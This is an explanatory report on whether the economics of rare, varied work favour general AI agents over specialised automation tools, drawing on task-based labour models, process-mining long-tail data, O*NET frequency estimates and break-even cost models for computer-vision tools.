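# Do rare and varied tasks favor general AI agents over specialized tools?

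## The claim, the terms and the economics behind it

Automation is the transfer of work from people to machines or software. Most of it so far has gone to work that recurs often, because only heavy use repays the expense of designing, building and installing a machine. Plenty of other work is a long tail, meaning a great many kinds of task that are each rare. One argument is that the long tail favors general AI agents, which are systems that plan and act over many steps and that people can use for many kinds of work without rebuilding them. On this view, a tool for one rare job never pays for itself, while an agent that does ten thousand different rare jobs might. If that is right, the market will push toward general systems, and any plan to keep AI narrow, such as the researcher Eric Drexler's idea of many separate AI services, will have to work against that pressure.

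The same staff in a large university's personnel office handle both frequent and rare tasks. *Robotic Process Automation* (van der Aalst, Bichler and Heinzl, 2018) describes two universities, Eindhoven in the Netherlands and RWTH Aachen in Germany, because van der Aalst had just moved from one to the other. Both run separate systems for salaries, pensions, personnel, teaching, research, projects and finance, and all of them must be updated whenever someone joins or leaves. A large university hires hundreds of people a year. Its finance software and teaching platform don't exchange data, so staff type the same details into several systems and try to keep them consistent.

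The same clerks also get jobs that come up once a year or less. A researcher may want to merge pension rights from three countries, a grant may pay 40 percent of a salary in Swiss francs, or a dead professor's patent may earn royalties. For salary changes, which come every day, the university can pay programmers to connect the databases properly. For new hires, a cheaper script that fills in the forms may be worth having. Nobody will write software for the dead professor's royalties, so a clerk spends an afternoon on them. The question is what could do that work for less than the clerk costs.

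### Work as a set of tasks

Economists approach the question by breaking production into tasks and asking who or what does each one most cheaply. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, use the example of a shirt. Producing and selling it involves design, fiber extraction, spinning, weaving, dyeing, accounting, marketing, transport and sales. Either labor or capital (machines and software) can perform each task. Their model ranks tasks by how large an advantage people have over machines. Machines do the tasks below a certain threshold, and people do those above it. Automation raises the threshold, while new tasks appear at the top of the ranking, where people have the greatest advantage.

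The idea goes back at least to a 1961 model by the economist David Champernowne, according to Nakamura and Zeira (2018), in *Automation and Unemployment*. Their version gives the adoption rule in its barest form. Suppose a machine for task j costs k(j) units of capital and replaces one worker for one period, after which it wears out. With R standing for one plus the interest rate, and w for the wage, a producer uses the machine only if

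R × k(j) ≤ w.

A machine can therefore exist but go unused because human labor is cheaper. In *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth*, Zeira (1998) applied this reasoning across countries and concluded that innovations that save labor but need more capital spread only in countries with high productivity.

Cost matters only if the machine can do the task. To explain what computers can do, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, started from the Jacquard loom of 1801, which wove patterns from instructions on punched cards. Computers also carry out stored instructions quickly and exactly, so they can take over a task if someone can write down explicit rules for it. The paper calls these tasks "routine". Watching the temperature of a steel line is routine, but driving through city traffic and reading a scrawled check were not in 2003, because people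 do these things without being able to state the rules they follow.

Their production function puts the two kinds of work side by side:

Q = (L_R + C)^(1−β) × L_N^β

Here Q is output, L_R is routine labor, C is computer capital, L_N is nonroutine labor, and β, a number between zero and one, sets the weight of nonroutine work. The model adds computer capital to routine labor, which makes them interchangeable, so a fall in the price of computing lowers what employers will pay for routine work. Nonroutine labor enters separately and becomes more valuable as routine input gets cheaper. In US data for 1960 to 1998, Autor and his coauthors found the expected shift away from routine tasks from the 1970s on, mostly in industries that computerized fast. In the 1960s, before computers had spread, the shift was small and statistically insignificant.

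A task is "routine" in this sense if it follows rules that a programmer could write down, regardless of how often it comes up. A tax form required once in ten years can be routine. Millions of people drive every day, yet for decades no programmer could specify how to do it. Waymo's driverless taxis now carry passengers through city traffic, so the 2003 list of nonroutine tasks reflects a time when machines mostly did what programmers could spell out. Work can stay with people because nobody knows the rules, or because nobody would recover the cost of writing them down. The long-tail argument is mainly about the second reason.

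### Where frequency enters

The adoption rule above does not depend on how often a task comes up. *Automation*, a review of this literature (Restrepo 2023), models machines as "task-specific capital", meaning software and equipment for one particular process. A firm buys this capital at a constant cost per unit, so a machine that does the job for less than the worker saves money every time, however rarely the task comes up. Under these assumptions, the university would automate the patent royalties as readily as the payroll.

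A one-time cost for each task changes the economics of automation. Hubmer and Restrepo (2023), in *Not a Typical Firm*, add this cost to the model and illustrate it with a carmaker that wants to automate welding. Besides buying robots, the firm has to hire engineers to reorganize the plant, redesign some products and program the robots. The engineering cost is the same however many cars the firm makes, and the firm has to pay again to automate a second process. Similarly, developing logistics software and reorganizing around it costs as much for a thousand deliveries as for a million.

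This gives the two cost concepts on which the argument turns. Fixed cost is what a firm pays once per task type, for engineering, data and training. Per-use cost is what it pays for every instance, including computing, checking and the expected damage from errors. If F is the fixed cost, c the per-use cost, n the number of times the tool will do the job over its life, and w now the cost of having a person do it once, a specialized tool pays when

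F/n + c < w.

A €10,000 script adds €1 to the cost of each task if it handles 10,000 salary changes, but €10,000 if it handles a single patent estate. A tool's minimum viable scale is the volume at which its cost per task equals that of the alternative. Frequent, rule-bound work goes to machines first because clear rules keep the fixed cost (F) low and frequency spreads it over a large number of tasks (n).

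Survey evidence fits this account but does not quite prove it. Hubmer and Restrepo use a US government survey of 300,000 firms covering 2016 to 2018. Within narrowly defined industries, firms in the top one percent by employment were 1.71 times as likely to use automation technologies as firms between the 50th and 75th percentiles. The ratio was 1.68 for specialized software and 3 for robots. Large firms repeat each task more often, so they should be the ones to cross the threshold. But they can also borrow and hire engineers more easily, which would produce some of the same pattern, and firm size is only a rough measure of how often any one task recurs. Industrial robots provide more direct support. Hubmer and Restrepo note that the upfront cost of integrating a robot system far exceeds the system's price.

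The task model usually describes a machine replacing a worker outright, which is too stark for much of today's AI. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *Enhancing Worker Productivity Without Automating Tasks*, call the task-based approach the dominant framework for studying AI and labor, but point to growing evidence that workers more often use current AI as an aid. In the university office, an assistant that cuts the clerk's afternoon of work to an hour provides most of the saving without automating the task in the strict sense.

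### The long tail as a picture

Van der Aalst and colleagues drew the economics of office work as a curve, the "long tail of work". The horizontal axis lists the types of case from most to least frequent, and the height of the curve shows the number of cases of each type in a given period. The curve starts high, drops steeply and then stays near zero for a long stretch.

They divide it into three zones. On the left is traditional process automation, where enough cases follow the same structured process to make a dedicated system worth building. In the middle, work repeats, but too rarely to justify such a system. They place robotic process automation here, which is software that operates other programs through their screens, as a clerk would. It leaves the underlying systems unchanged, so the university does not have to rebuild its finance software to connect it to anything else. On the right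 are infrequent and exceptional cases, which people handle as they arise.

In the cost formula, the borders between the zones depend on F. Vendors in the 1990s sold "straight-through processing", which was supposed to run whole processes with no human involvement but suited only a few at the left edge. Screen-operating software was cheaper to install, so the border of what was worth automating moved to the right. According to the long-tail argument, general agents will move it much further by sharing costs across task types instead of reducing the cost of each separate tool.

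Van der Aalst and his coauthors drew the curve as a sketch, without plotting data. They say that one "typically" sees a Pareto distribution, in which 20 percent of case types account for 80 percent of cases. The other 80 percent of types then make up only 20 percent of cases, but these cases take much more time than the frequent ones. Counting cases could therefore badly understate how many working hours go to the rare ones.

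The drawing labels its right-hand end as work that "can only be done by humans", but the accompanying text makes the weaker claim that automating this work is not always possible or economically viable. Spreading costs more widely helps only where the obstacle is economic. Van der Aalst and his coauthors group similar cases into one type when the same procedure works for all of them, so whether two cases count as one type depends on who or what handles them. A script may need separate versions for new hires from France and Turkey because the forms differ, while an experienced clerk would treat both as the same job. The tail is therefore shorter for a sufficiently flexible worker, human or machine.

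### Breadth and autonomy

In this report, a specialized tool is a system built or trained for one type of task or a narrow family of them. The pocket calculator is a pure case. *Remote Labor Index* (2025), a test of AI on freelance projects, contrasts the calculator, which replaced human calculators at one task, with people, who can take up other work because they have general cognitive skills. It places current AI closer to people. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, grade how general a system is. The scale runs from G.1 (mastery of one task that doesn't transfer even to closely related ones) through G.2 (a family of related tasks) and G.3 (several different domains), up to G.5 (all human cognitive work).

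A system's breadth is the number of task types it covers, and its autonomy is how much it does without supervision. The two are easy to confuse because the word "agent" suggests both. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) found no standard definition of the word. They quote OpenAI's definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic's definition describes language models that direct their own processes and use of tools. Both definitions concern autonomy, so a program that only booked dentist appointments could satisfy either.

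Kasirzadeh and Gabriel score the two properties separately. Autonomy runs from A.0 (complete dependence on the user) to A.5 (no oversight). Their four examples are now old systems, but they show how much a system's two scores can differ.

| System | Autonomy | Breadth (generality) |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | A.3 | G.1 |
| Waymo driverless car | A.4 | G.2 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, chat only | A.2 | G.3 |
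| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | A.3 | G.3 |

The car is the most autonomous of the four, but it can only drive. ChatGPT-3.5 could translate, give advice and write code, but it needed a person's input at every step.

Products on the market also vary in autonomy. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 general-purpose systems and excludes agents built only for coding or legal analysis. On a five-level scale of autonomy, the chat assistants mostly work at levels one to three, taking turns with the user. Browser agents reach levels four and five, and some give the user no way to intervene until they have finished.

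The long-tail argument is mainly about breadth, because a system that covers many task types can spread its fixed cost across them. Autonomy matters because it affects the cost of each use. If a clerk has to sit beside the agent all afternoon, the university saves nothing, however many other jobs the agent can do.

### Four premises

With these terms the argument comes down to four claims, each of which evidence could overturn.

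1. Much of the work that remains to be automated is rare and varied. This would be false if most of the hours people still work went to a modest number of frequent task types that resist automation for other reasons. Nobody may know the rules, or customers may want to deal with a person, a possibility that Restrepo allows for in customer service. The argument might then still hold for the tail, but the tail would be a small corner of the economy.

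2. A specialized tool cannot recover its fixed cost on rare tasks. A job that comes up once a year in Aachen may come up thousands of times a year across all universities, and a supplier could build one tool and sell it to every one of them. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) makes this point about AI systems for computer vision: firms that each develop their own duplicate the fixed cost, which leaves room for intermediaries where the task is standardized enough. It also finds that such suppliers are generally not yet available at the level of whole industries. The premise fails if this kind of pooling reaches most of the tail, or if building a tool becomes so cheap that even a handful of uses repays it.

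3. A general agent shares most of its cost across tasks. Its core is a foundation model, which a developer trains once on broad data and then adapts to many uses. Nearly all the agents in the index that Staufer and colleagues compiled run on just three families of such models. But the university still has to give the agent access to its pension records and explain its own odd rules. If this last-mile customization has to start afresh for each task type and costs about as much as a specialized tool, the sharing is an illusion. There is a smaller toll as well. *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (2026), a study of data from the AI company Perplexity, models agents as costlier to hand a task to than chat assistants but cheaper for each step they then carry out. That handover cost is fixed with respect to the number of steps. If the user has to brief the agent anew on every occasion, it belongs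 with the per-use cost, and no amount of sharing removes it.

4. The agent's results are good enough to use. They have to be good on task types for which nobody specifically trained it, an ability known as transfer. They also have to be cheap to check. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) sets two hurdles for automating a task: a machine has to produce the output affordably, and a person has to be able to verify it affordably. Rare work may be at its worst on the second, because a clerk who sees a patent estate once in a career is poorly placed to spot a mistake in one. The premise is false wherever checking, redoing and the occasional costly error together come to more than the afternoon the clerk would have spent.

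## Measuring how much work is rare

The first premise, that much of the remaining work is rare and varied, is a claim about quantities. Testing it takes five steps:

1. Choose a unit, which means deciding when two pieces of work belong to the same task type.
2. Count how often each type occurs in a year.
3. Rank the types from most to least frequent.
4. Weight each type by its labor cost, which is the number of instances times the hours per instance times the hourly wage.
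5. Mark the types that machines already handle and set them aside.

The fourth step can reverse the result. Suppose the university's personnel office handles 10,000 salary changes a year at three minutes each, plus 200 unusual cases at four hours each. The unusual cases are 2 percent of all cases but take 62 percent of the hours.

Two kinds of data are available for parts of this procedure. Government surveys of occupations cover the whole economy but describe work coarsely. Business software logs are very detailed, but each covers a single process.

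### Counting with a survey of occupations

The broadest source is O*NET's *Task Statements*, a file in the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. Its August 2026 release contains 18,838 short task descriptions, each linked to exactly one occupation. For most occupations, the database also includes workers' and occupational experts' ratings of how important each task is and how often it comes up.

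O*NET's *Task Categories* lists seven possible answers to the frequency question, from "yearly or less" to "hourly or more". *Working with AI* (2025) converts these answers to occurrences per year: 1, 4, 24, 104, 260, 780 and 2,080. It then averages these numbers over the people surveyed, multiplies by the share who consider the task relevant to their job, and multiplies by employment in the occupation. If 50,000 people each do something once a year, it happens 50,000 times a year nationally. For a supplier that could sell one tool to every office, the national total is the relevant number.

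These conversions are rough. *Working with AI* treats "several times daily" as three times per working day, while *Estimating time spent on work tasks* (Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) treats it as twice. Comparing occupations is harder still because, according to *Opening the Frey/Osborne Black Box* (2016), the frequency ratings are very consistent within one job but vary a lot between jobs and can even seem contradictory.

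The survey also doesn't record how long tasks take. In *Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work*, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) estimate each task's share of a job from its frequency to see whether jobs center on a small core or are spread across many activities. Those shares measure time only if all tasks within an occupation take equally long. In the personnel office, that would mean assuming that a salary change takes as long as work on a patent estate.

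Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues estimated the missing durations. They had a language model, GPT-5.2, compare pairs of tasks within each occupation and judge which takes longer to do once. They then used an optimization program to search for durations that fit this ranking and, when multiplied by the survey frequencies, added up to a seven-hour day. To check the rankings, they asked 52 workers in five occupations to rank their own tasks. The correlation between the model's ranking and the workers' ranged from 0.50 to 0.66, about as close as a typical worker's ranking came to the group's combined ranking.

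They found that a task's frequency is a poor guide to how much time it takes up. The rankings of tasks by frequency and by time were significantly correlated in only 131 of 876 occupations. In those 131, the average correlation was negative (−0.32), so rarer tasks tended to take up more of the day. This supports the long-tail argument, because it means that counting instances understates rare work.

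But the method may exaggerate the effect. Where several sets of durations fit, the program picks the one with the widest gap between the longest and shortest tasks, which could push hours toward long, rare tasks. For 64 percent of occupations, the researchers also had to drop some of the ranking constraints to get any solution. When they reran the analysis to spread time as evenly as possible, their conclusions about AI's effect on occupations hardly changed. They did not report the same check for the link between frequency and time.

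Even with perfect durations, the list of tasks would leave out much of the rare work. It has about 20 entries per occupation, so it won't include a task like handling a dead professor's patent royalties. The frequency scale also stops at "yearly or less", which puts an annual report in the same category as something a clerk does once in a career. Some entries also combine many kinds of work. For survey researchers, a single O*NET entry covers interviews, questionnaires, focus groups, market surveys, opinion polls, literature reviews and file reviews.

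Researchers sometimes remove the rare entries too. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) started with 18,796 task statements and kept only tasks that can be done on a computer, belong to mainly computer-based occupations, and are done more than once a month. These filters and a check for missing labels left 2,131 statements. Dropping infrequent tasks is reasonable in a study of typical work, but it leaves this study without data on the tasks where, according to the long-tail argument, agents matter most.

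### Counting with event logs

An event log is the record that business software keeps as work passes through it. Each row records a step, the time it happened and the case it belongs to, such as a particular purchase order. A case's steps, in order, form its path, and cases with the same path belong to the same "variant".

Van der Aalst, Bichler and Heinzl only sketched their long-tail curve, but *Structuring Behavior or Not, That Is the Question* (van der Aalst, 2019) gives figures for a process found in almost every organization: ordering goods, receiving them and paying the invoice. The textbook version has seven steps. The 2,654 purchase orders in the paper's sample followed 685 different paths. The most common path accounted for 201 orders and the next for 170. Sixty-eight percent of the paths occurred only once, and together they made up 17 percent of the orders. The most frequent 31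 percent of paths covered 82 percent of orders.

So even a standard office process has a long list of rare variants, but most orders follow paths that recur. Those recurring paths may not account for most of the work, however. In *Process Mining and RPA*, van der Aalst writes that the 20 percent of cases outside the simple majority consume 80 percent of an organization's resources. That would mean an unusual case uses, on average, 16 times the resources of an ordinary one. This is plausible for the patent estate, but the article offers no measurement to support the figure.

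In *On the Composition of the Long Tail of Business Processes*, Fischer, Hofmann and colleagues (2020) looked for the tail across several companies. They defined indicators that rank processes automatically from execution data, applied them to each company's logs, and compared the top-ranked variants with those further down. The distribution was long-tailed in every company and on every indicator. Variants in the tail ran less often, involved fewer customer contacts and had more stakeholders. Because there are more stakeholders, a machine that takes over such a case has to get information or approval from more people.

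This ranking measures how much a process is worth to managers who want to improve it, not how many hours it takes. In a related study, *Prioritizing and Organizing the Modeling of the Long Tail of Business Processes*, Fischer, Imgrund and Janiesch (2020) found that lower-ranked processes at one small or medium-sized German company were less important and less feasible to change. These processes were about as dysfunctional as the higher-ranked ones but got less attention. In a lecture on this research, *The Long Tail of Business Processes*, Janiesch (2022) describes a medium-sized firm with 235 processes important enough to have an owner. Conventional process management would handle fewer than 5 percent of these at a time.

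Janiesch also sets a stricter standard for the term "long tail". The tail must hold more than half of the total, so an 80/20 distribution doesn't qualify. The purchasing process falls well short of this standard when counted by orders. It could still meet it when counted by hours of work, but this kind of event log can't be used to check, because it records when each step happened, and the gap between two steps may be time spent working or time the file sat in a queue.

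### Rarity depends on the unit

All these counts depend on the unit chosen in the first step of the procedure. Van der Aalst (2020), in *On the Pareto Principle in Process Mining*, gives an extreme example of a log with 14,992 cases, no two of which follow the same path. Each case is its own variant, so there are no common variants to automate. After he deletes the infrequent steps from every case, 20 variants remain, and the four most common cover 80 percent of the cases.

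The new frequencies are 4,999, 3,332, 2,221, 1,481 and so on, each almost exactly two-thirds of the one before. Frequencies in real offices are rarely this regular, which suggests he constructed the numbers as an illustration. They illustrate how the choice of unit can create or remove a tail, but they are not evidence of how much real work is rare.

A smaller example in the same paper shows the mechanism. Van der Aalst measures variety by entropy,

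H = −Σ p × log₂(p),

where p is each variant's share of the cases. Entropy is zero if every case follows the same path, and it rises as cases spread over more paths. He builds three logs of 100 cases each, with letters standing for steps:

- In the first log, 70 cases follow the path a-b-c-d and 30 follow a-c-b-d. The entropy is 0.88.
- In the second, ten of the cases each contain one extra step, such as a phone call that is usually unnecessary. There are five kinds of extra step, and each occurs twice. The number of variants rises from two to seven and the entropy to 1.47, although he has added only ten steps to the original 400.
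- In the third, he inserts random steps until every case is unique. Entropy reaches its maximum for 100 cases, 6.64, even though the same four steps still run through all of them.

If he removes every step that occurs fewer than ten times, the second log goes back to two variants. The third log goes back to the original 70 and 30, as long as each inserted step was rare.

He also calculates entropy for the steps themselves, ignoring their order. It rises only from 2 in the first log to 2.17 in the second, so the steps are barely more varied even though the cases are much more so. Likewise, the 685 purchase-order paths may consist largely of a few familiar steps in different orders. A tool that pays invoices doesn't need information about the path each invoice took.

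However, filtering is a problem when studying automation, because somebody still has to do the deleted steps. If the unusual phone call takes two hours and the four standard steps take a minute each, the filtered log describes the process well but leaves out most of the working time.

The database of occupations raises the same problem on a larger scale. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) groups 10,708 tasks into 1,748 broader "detailed work activities", about six tasks to each, by combining similar tasks from different occupations. Counting activities instead of tasks makes the same work look less varied. To make the comparison possible, the study also leaves out activities that occur in only one occupation, which may include some of the more unusual ones.

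For the long-tail argument, it is useful to count a task as a new type when a machine needs new engineering, data or training to do it. Van der Aalst notes that interface changes cause problems for software robots that work through the screen, so even a redesigned form may be a new task type for them. The same work therefore has a longer tail of rare task types for such a robot than for a clerk or a flexible agent.

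This makes the premise harder to test, because an estimate of how much work is rare for ordinary software may be a poor guide to how much is rare for an agent. It would also be circular to call two jobs "the same" because an agent can do both, and then conclude that agents are good at varied work. To avoid that, researchers have to define the task types by what a specialized tool would need before they test the agent on them.

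### How heavy the tail is

Once the units are fixed, a simple formula describes how work spreads over them. The linguist George Kingsley Zipf observed that a word's frequency in a language is roughly inversely proportional to its rank in the frequency table, so the tenth most common word appears about a tenth as often as the most common one. The general form is

f(r) = C / r^s,

where f(r) is how often the task type with rank r occurs, C sets the overall scale, and the exponent s controls how quickly frequency falls. A large s concentrates work in a few types, and a small s spreads it out. For an imaginary economy with 10,000 task types, the formula gives these shares of all instances:

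| Exponent s | Top 100 types | Top 2,000 types | Remaining 8,000 types |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9% | 44% | 56% |
| 1 | 53% | 84% | 16% |
| 1.5 | 93% | 99% | 1% |

An exponent of 1 gives something close to the 80/20 rule. By Janiesch's standard, only the first row has a true long tail.

An exponent of 1 is also a mathematical boundary. Above it, the sum of 1/r^s approaches a limit as the list gets longer, so adding more rare types changes little. At 1 or below, the sum keeps growing, and a long enough list of rare types eventually outweighs any fixed group of common ones. Increasing the number of types from 10,000 to a million lowers the top 100's share from 53 to 36 percent if the exponent is 1, but the share stays above 92 percent if the exponent is 1.5. How finely someone divides the work into types therefore affects this share most when the exponent is low.

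The purchase orders fall near this boundary. With an exponent of 1 and 685 variants, the formula predicts that the top 8 percent of variants account for 65 percent of orders and the top 31 percent account for 84 percent. Van der Aalst's figures are 63 and 82 percent. The fit is worse for the most common path, where the formula predicts 373 orders and the log has 201. One process at one company is weak evidence about the economy. The variants are also paths through a process, which may not match what a tool would treat as separate tasks.

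If rarer jobs take longer, weighting by hours of labor instead of number of instances lowers the exponent. Suppose the time per instance rises with rank as r^t. The hours spent on each type then follow 1/r^(s−t). If s is 1 and t is 0.5, the most common of the 10,000 types might take three minutes each time and the rarest five hours. The exponent for hours is then 0.5, which is the first row of the table, and the 8,000 rarest types account for 56 percent of all hours, compared with 16 percent of instances.

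So the premise depends heavily on t, which is hard to observe. The estimates by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that rarer tasks do take longer each time, since otherwise frequency would track hours much more closely. But the estimates compare tasks from a list of about 20 within a job, and may not hold for types ranked thousands of places lower. We also can't safely extend the curve from frequent tasks to rare ones, because small differences in the exponent produce very different tails. The number of types that fall below a tool's minimum viable scale depends on that unmeasured part of the curve.

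### Frequent work that people still do

The rival account is that most of the work left to people is frequent but hard to automate. Drivers, cleaners, care workers and customer service staff do much the same kinds of thing every day. These jobs employ a lot of people, as approximate figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics for May 2023 show:

| Occupation | Employees | Median annual pay |
|---|---|---|
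| Home health and personal care aides | 3.7 million | $34,000 |
| Customer service representatives | 2.9 million | $40,000 |
| Janitors and cleaners | 2.2 million | $35,000 |
| Heavy truck drivers | 2 million | $54,000 |

Together, these four occupations employ nearly 11 million people, about 7 percent of the 151.9 million employees in that year's survey. Adding nursing assistants, hotel cleaners, delivery drivers and similar occupations would raise the figure considerably. These workers' share of total wages is smaller than their share of jobs because most of them earn less than the national median of about $48,000. A machine that replaces an hour of their labor therefore saves less money. The four occupations alone cannot account for most of the work that remains, so the rival account holds only if other jobs also contain frequent, difficult tasks.

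Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues mainly studied "exposure", meaning tasks on which a language model could save a good deal of time. They found that weighting tasks by time, instead of counting them as is usual, lowered measured exposure in most occupations. By count, 44 percent of a massage therapist's tasks are exposed, including treatment plans, records and referrals. Those tasks take only 16 percent of the therapist's working hours, and the rest goes mainly to hands-on work. For forest and conservation workers, 29 percent of tasks are exposed but only about 4 percent of the time, because they spend most of the day running machinery, cutting trees and maintaining campsites.

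Customer service shows the same pattern. Representatives were among the 25 most exposed occupations when the researchers counted tasks, but not when they counted hours. Updating a record or answering a simple inquiry is quick, while a few tasks that need judgment or personal contact take up more of the day. Some analytical jobs went the other way. For actuaries, who calculate insurance risks, exposed work makes up 37 percent of tasks but 89 percent of time, because analyzing statistics and calculating premiums fill most of their week.

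These results partly support the rival account. They show that workers spend a large part of the day on tasks that language models don't speed up much, and several of these tasks are frequent. A dental hygienist, for example, removes deposits from teeth about six times a day, according to the survey. Van der Aalst's papers on office automation likewise describe some steps that stay with people because they need a physical check or because regulations require human approval. But exposure measures what language models can help with, and the study doesn't separate the unexposed hours into frequent and rare tasks.

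The two accounts are also harder to separate than they first appear. "Driving a truck" is one task that fills the whole day, but a driverless truck also has to cope with a mattress on the road, a police officer waving traffic through a red light and thousands of other uncommon situations. Described at that level, driving also has a long tail of rare tasks. Yet Waymo's specialized car now does this job in cities. Its developers could spend heavily on rare situations because they all arise within one very frequent job, and every trip helps pay for the work. Variety inside a frequent task can therefore favor an expensive specialized tool over a general agent.

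The patent estate is different because there isn't a large volume of similar work over which to spread the cost of a system. Customer service probably includes both unusual versions of common problems and problems that are rare altogether. A company that gets a million calls about late parcels can pay for a system that handles every odd version of that complaint, but it may get too few calls about parcels containing a relative's ashes to pay for a system that handles those.

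Neither the occupational survey nor an event log records why a person still does a piece of work. An hour spent handling a dead professor's royalties or helping a patient wash counts as human labor either way, but a lower fixed cost of automation might by itself be enough to automate the royalty work and not the washing.

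## Working out when a specialized tool pays for itself

The price at which a specialized tool would take over the royalty work depends on how much of that work there is. Adam Smith argued in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) that the size of the market limits how far people can specialize. His example was a nail maker in the Scottish Highlands. Someone who makes only nails can make a thousand a day, or 300,000 in a working year, but a remote Highland district would not buy even a thousand in a year, so nobody there could live by the trade.

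Stigler (1951), in *The Division of Labor is Limited by the Extent of the Market*, applied the principle to firms. In a small industry, each firm does everything itself, including activities that would cost less per unit in bulk. Once the industry is large enough, a specialist can take over one of those activities for all the firms. The economics blog antidismal (2016) redraws his cost curves to show that the average cost of the original firms' final product falls when they buy the activity at a constant price instead of doing it in-house, where it is expensive at low volume.

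Like a nail maker, a specialized tool does only one kind of work, so it pays for itself only if there is enough of that work to do.

### The break-even volume

Let F now stand for the tool's fixed cost per year, with the cost of building it spread over its working life, and n for the number of instances a year. Setting the tool's cost per instance, F/n + c, equal to the human cost, w, gives a break-even volume of

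n* = F / (w − c).

Suppose a tool costs $150,000 to build, lasts five years and needs $30,000 of upkeep a year. Ignoring interest, its annual fixed cost F is $60,000. If a person costs $30 per instance and the tool costs $1, the break-even volume n* is 60,000 / 29, or about 2,070 instances a year, which is roughly eight every working day.

The break-even volume n* rises in proportion to F, but it rises only slightly with the per-use cost c while c is small. Raising c from $1 to $5 increases n* from 2,070 to 2,400. Raising c to $25, perhaps because someone has to check nearly everything the tool does, increases n* to 12,000.

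If c is small, the formula also reduces to the rule of thumb that the tool pays for itself when the yearly wage bill for the task exceeds F. The number of instances matters only because it affects that bill. At $30 an hour, the personnel office's 10,000 three-minute salary changes cost $15,000 a year, and its 200 four-hour oddities cost $24,000. A $60,000-a-year tool would not pay for itself on either task, although a simple $10,000 script would recover its cost on the salary changes within a year. The oddities come closer to justifying the expensive tool, but they are 200 different jobs, and one specialized tool could not do them all.

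### What goes into the fixed cost

In 2024, Svanberg, Li and colleagues, in *Beyond AI Exposure*, worked out these costs for computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. They assumed that a firm takes a pretrained vision model and adapts it to one task. Over a life of L years, the tool costs

C = E + D + T + Σ [ (M + K × D) / (1 + d)^t + (R + K × T) / ((1 + d)(1 + m))^t ],

where the sum runs over the years t = 0 to L − 1. The discount rate d is 5 percent, m is the 22 percent yearly decline in computing prices, and K is the number of times a year the firm retrains the model. L is five years. The other letters are the costs themselves:

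| Term | What it pays for | Base assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering (E) | A six-month project to build and install the tool | $1,765,000 |
| Maintenance (M) | Engineers' time to keep it working | $242,840 a year |
| Data (D) | Labeled example images | Free to about $21 per image, depending on the task |
| Training (T) | Cloud computing to adapt the model | $0.34 per hour of processor time |
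| Retraining (K × D and K × T) | New images and computing as conditions change | Once a year, on the same scale as the first training |
| Running (R) | Computing for everyday use | About $800 a year per full-time job replaced |

Running the tool costs almost nothing. The model includes an hour of computing for every hour of human work, which is generous, because the processor could classify about 50 million images in that time. The main cost is engineering. E and five years of M have a combined present value of $2.9 million, or about $630,000 a year. Even without counting the cost of images, the tool could break even only if a firm were paying people at least that much each year to do this one task.

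The engineering figure is weakly supported because it comes from a single case study, a demand-forecasting project with six IBM engineers at $40,000 a month each, which the researchers applied to every vision task. They also priced a "bare-bones" version, with a much smaller team, free data and free computing, at the equivalent of about $160,000 a year.

Data costs rise steeply with the accuracy required. In the model's equation, halving the error rate multiplies the number of images needed by about 320. However, the equation is based on systems that were at most 95 percent accurate. About 40 percent of the tasks require higher accuracy, so their cost estimates are extrapolations.

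Svanberg and her coauthors illustrate the model with a small bakery, where bakers check the ingredients for spoilage by looking at them, a task that a camera and a trained model could do. US occupational data imply that checking food quality makes up about 6 percent of a baker's duties. With five bakers earning $48,000 each, the bakery could save about $14,000 a year, but the tool would cost many times that amount.

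Bakers check their ingredients all the time, but five bakers don't do it enough to pay for the tool. Its minimum viable scale is about 55 bakers with the bare-bones costs, or about 220 with the full engineering costs, plus enough more to pay for the images. An industrial bakery might reach that scale.

### How much vision work cleared the threshold

To apply the model to the whole US economy, Svanberg and colleagues went through the O*NET task list by hand and found 414 tasks in nonfarm businesses that computer vision could do. They then surveyed people who knew the jobs and got an average of nine responses per task. The main question was how often a worker could get the task wrong before the employer gave it to someone else. They combined the answers with wage data and census figures on firm sizes to compare the cost of a tool with the cost of labor for each task and firm size.

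No dataset records how many people do each task in a given firm, so those numbers had to be estimated. Each worker's pay was divided among tasks by their importance ratings in O*NET, not by the time each task takes.

For individual firms, tools were worth building only for tasks that made up 23 percent of the pay for vision work. The median employee worked in a firm where almost no vision task was worth automating. Even a firm with 5,000 employees could profitably automate less than a tenth of its vision work. Changing one cost assumption at a time raised the 23 percent to at most 33 percent, and using the bare-bones costs raised it to 49 percent.

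Repeating the same calculation for tools at different prices gives the closest available measure of the tail in dollars. Some tasks are spread so thinly across small, low-wage firms that even a $1,000 system would cost more than it saved. Others would justify spending more than $100 million. Between these extremes, the price of a system has to fall exponentially for the automated share to rise linearly.

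These results support the second premise, but the researchers left out tasks that are "not repetitive". For example, they did not count checking how costumes look under stage lights as a task for computer vision, because a costume attendant does it once per production, to new standards each time. The 23 percent therefore describes fairly repetitive work, most of which was still too scattered across firms for a specialized tool to pay for itself. Rare tasks like the costume attendant's would do worse, but the study gives no figure for them.

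The estimate is also dated, since it uses prices from about 2022 and 2023 and a model the size of VGG-19, an image classifier from 2014. Svanberg and colleagues thought foundation models were unlikely to replace specialized ones entirely, partly because they expected rising training costs to slow progress, but progress has not slowed. Their other reason, that developers of foundation models may lack specialized data, has held up better. For example, one company they studied wanted to recognize its own spare parts in customers' photographs, and the developer of a foundation model is unlikely to have pictures of every manufacturer's parts.

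### Paying for accuracy

*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, from March 2026, has several of the same authors and covers nearly the same list of vision tasks. The main change is that the firm no longer has to choose between replacing the worker and doing nothing. It chooses an accuracy, a, to minimize

(1 − δ × r(a)) × W + κ(a).

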